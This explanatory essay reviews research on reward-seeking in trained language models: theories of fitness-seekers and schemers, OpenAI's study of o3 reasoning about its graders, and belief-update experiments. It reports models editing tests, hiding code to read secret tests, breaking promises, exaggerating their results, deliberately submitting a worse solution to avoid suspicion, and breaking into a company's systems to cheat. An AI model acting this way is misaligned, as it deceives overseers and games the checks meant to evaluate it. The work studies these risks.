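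An animal's reward system goes on working wherever the animal is, but a network in ordinary use often receives no reward. A forager will eventually stop visiting a tree that no longer produces fruit, whereas a network whose weights no longer change can keep a useless habit indefinitely, unless something in its current task leads it to act differently. The comparison with animals is therefore less reliable for habits, and a desire for reward is hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) finds it unclear what a network that wants only reward would do when none is available. It might act as if it were still in training, in case it was, and developers might in fact continue to train it.

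### Which motives selection by behaviour favours

Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict a network's motives from the effects those motives have during training. They say a motive gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. In their simplified example, a coding network gets one reward for passing tests and another from a model that judges its work.

They find three types of motive that would do as well as possible in training. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or something else closely connected with being selected, for its own sake. A "schemer" wants something it can get only after training, such as long-term power, and seeks a high score to reach that point. The third type is a mixture of narrower motives, such as pleasing the judge and passing faulty tests, that together produce the highest score.

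The motive the developers intended is at a disadvantage whenever the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader runs ten tests, one of which is wrong. A network that pursues correct programs scores 9, and one that pursues the grader's approval scores 10. If the intended motive starts with 20 times as much influence, and each round of training multiplies each motive's influence by its score, the two will have equal influence after about 28 rounds. Real training is less regular, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect the starting point to matter. Many models finish training without discovering some tricks that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text.

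Their model also shows how training can strengthen, or fail to strengthen, an aim that differs slightly from reward. Imagine a network that pursues a high number in the log file where its rewards are stored. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, it may do so, and that won't strengthen the motive. The number in the log, like the taste of sweetness, is a good enough target only while the agent can't get it without the thing it usually accompanies.

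Even "reward" has several meanings. *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a network that pursues reward over a whole task from one that pursues only the reward following its current action, and from one that tries to keep people using it. If training gives a single reward at the end of each task, the first two behave identically. They can behave differently if rewards also arrive during the task, because the second disregards rewards from earlier steps.

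Mallen and Shlegeris present these motives as a way to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and desires. They acknowledge that their definition could fit any behaviour, since we can always say a network wants to do exactly what it does. The function U has the same problem. Their account becomes testable only when it predicts what a network will do in a new situation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or a model's internal states.

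### Models that reason about their graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this reasoning in saved versions (checkpoints) of the company's model o3. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards or monitoring that the task doesn't mention.

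Metagaming increased during this stage, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaved as its developers intended. In the second kind of test, the share of answers in which the model wrote it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also increased in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length. In one task, the model wrote that it cared only about its grade for that conversation.

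Such remarks are weak evidence of what a model wants. In the task that produced that remark, the model reasoned increasingly about what would earn a reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. Safety training had mixed effects. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of answers in the released version, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In another task, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming and misconduct both increased. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether a fall in metagaming means the model has stopped thinking about its grader or only stopped writing about it.

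*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a more direct conflict. The instructions ask for one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt suggests that another kind will earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, even when the hint was in a programming language known for being almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint after a warning that people would review its reasoning, and sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

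The model seems to have been aiming at an external record, since it gave up the requested answer for one it expected to score well. But a network can want a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter argued that a schemer wouldn't have exposed itself so easily. The post's author replied that the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think exposure would have bad consequences for it. The author's view is that "we can't tell what it is".

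### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A capable model may also recognise a hint in a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by changing a model's beliefs through further training on thousands of false documents, including news articles and company memos, about what different parties prefer. In the documents for one copy of the model, its grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the researchers reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

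They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured:

gap = rate of a style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate of that style when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. The two parties' wishes must conflict because in earlier trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

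To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it gave the wrong answer for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, so the training may have been incomplete, but the error makes small gaps hard to interpret.

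The researchers then tested four checkpoints of o3 on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, whether the grader was set against the users, the company's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was clear on two of the main sets of tasks and mixed on two others.

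In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

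This resembles the devaluation test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. The model learned from documents what its grader wanted and changed its behaviour without being rewarded for the change. A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain both figures in the bottom row. The late checkpoint's choice depended on what it believed about an external verdict.

The model might treat the grader as the authority on what counts as good work without wanting the verdict itself, as a pupil might follow a teacher's rules without caring about marks. To test this, researchers would need to make the model choose between doing what the grader prefers and getting a high score in some other way. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means. Their evidence of an increase comes from one training run, and the false documents may have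 changed more than the beliefs they targeted.

### After a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is getting a high score by a method the developers didn't intend. Redwood Research trained two models on programming tasks in which they could edit the tests, and both learned to edit them. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same false documents and tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

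The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them. The difference between 86 and 15 shows that similar training can have very different effects. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that the first model reasoned more openly about reward.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead it to misbehave in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that such models treat the grader's approval as something separate from doing the task. The spread doesn't establish that by itself, because a model could instead have learned a general disposition to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid's tests on o3 and found no misconduct, even though o3 reasoned a lot about its graders. Successful reward hacking had been rare in that part of its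 training, which may explain the difference.

Newer models give some clearer examples of aiming at a record. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the research organisation METR, in which the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the contents of secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so it can't have been seeking only the highest score on that task.

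### Signs inside the network

A model can represent its grader internally without writing about it. Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of a sample of training tasks, including some that never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that patterns of activity differed between tasks that were easier to cheat on and tasks that were harder to cheat on. When they suppressed the patterns associated with a grader, the model earned less reward.

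A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports that most of the time the model seemed only to believe that someone would grade its work. Suppressing this belief mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and didn't lead to any serious misconduct. The same patterns were less active in ordinary use.

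These findings show that a representation of the grader can affect what a model does. As with the neurons that tracked the value of juice in monkeys, this is not evidence that the model values the representation itself. To find a wireheader, researchers would have to offer a model the activity that normally accompanies success, without a finished task or a good score, and make sure it understood the offer. None of these experiments included such a test, so they don't show whether any current model values its own internal states.

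### Reflexes and aims

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) doubts that these models pursue reward everywhere. During an evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat. Yet nostalgebraist used GPT-5.6 Sol almost daily to discuss software design and write code, and hardly ever saw it cheat. A model that treated every request as an exam would waste time looking for hidden answers, and few people would find it useful.

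Nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". As an example of a reflex, a model may exaggerate how well its work went, agree that the user dislikes this, and then do it again. If it wanted to satisfy the user, or even just to appear successful, it should adapt. A model that keeps exaggerating after it knows this is unwelcome is more like the rat that keeps pressing a lever for a food it now dislikes.

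Schoen replied that models do cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming, and that the experiment with false documents shows them adapting to what they think a grader wants. Nostalgebraist accepted that they adapt but maintained that this depends on the context. Another commenter suggested that even a model that always seeks reward could be pleasant to work with. It would exploit a grader if it could guess how the grader works, but otherwise its best strategy may be to do what the user wants. A model that behaves well in ordinary conversation could therefore be aiming at either reward or the task.

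Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, not of the model as a whole. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that seems to care about reward hacking when it writes code but behaves well in conversation. If that description is right, no short list of goals will cover everything such a network does, and researchers have to establish the domain of its utility function separately for each kind of task.
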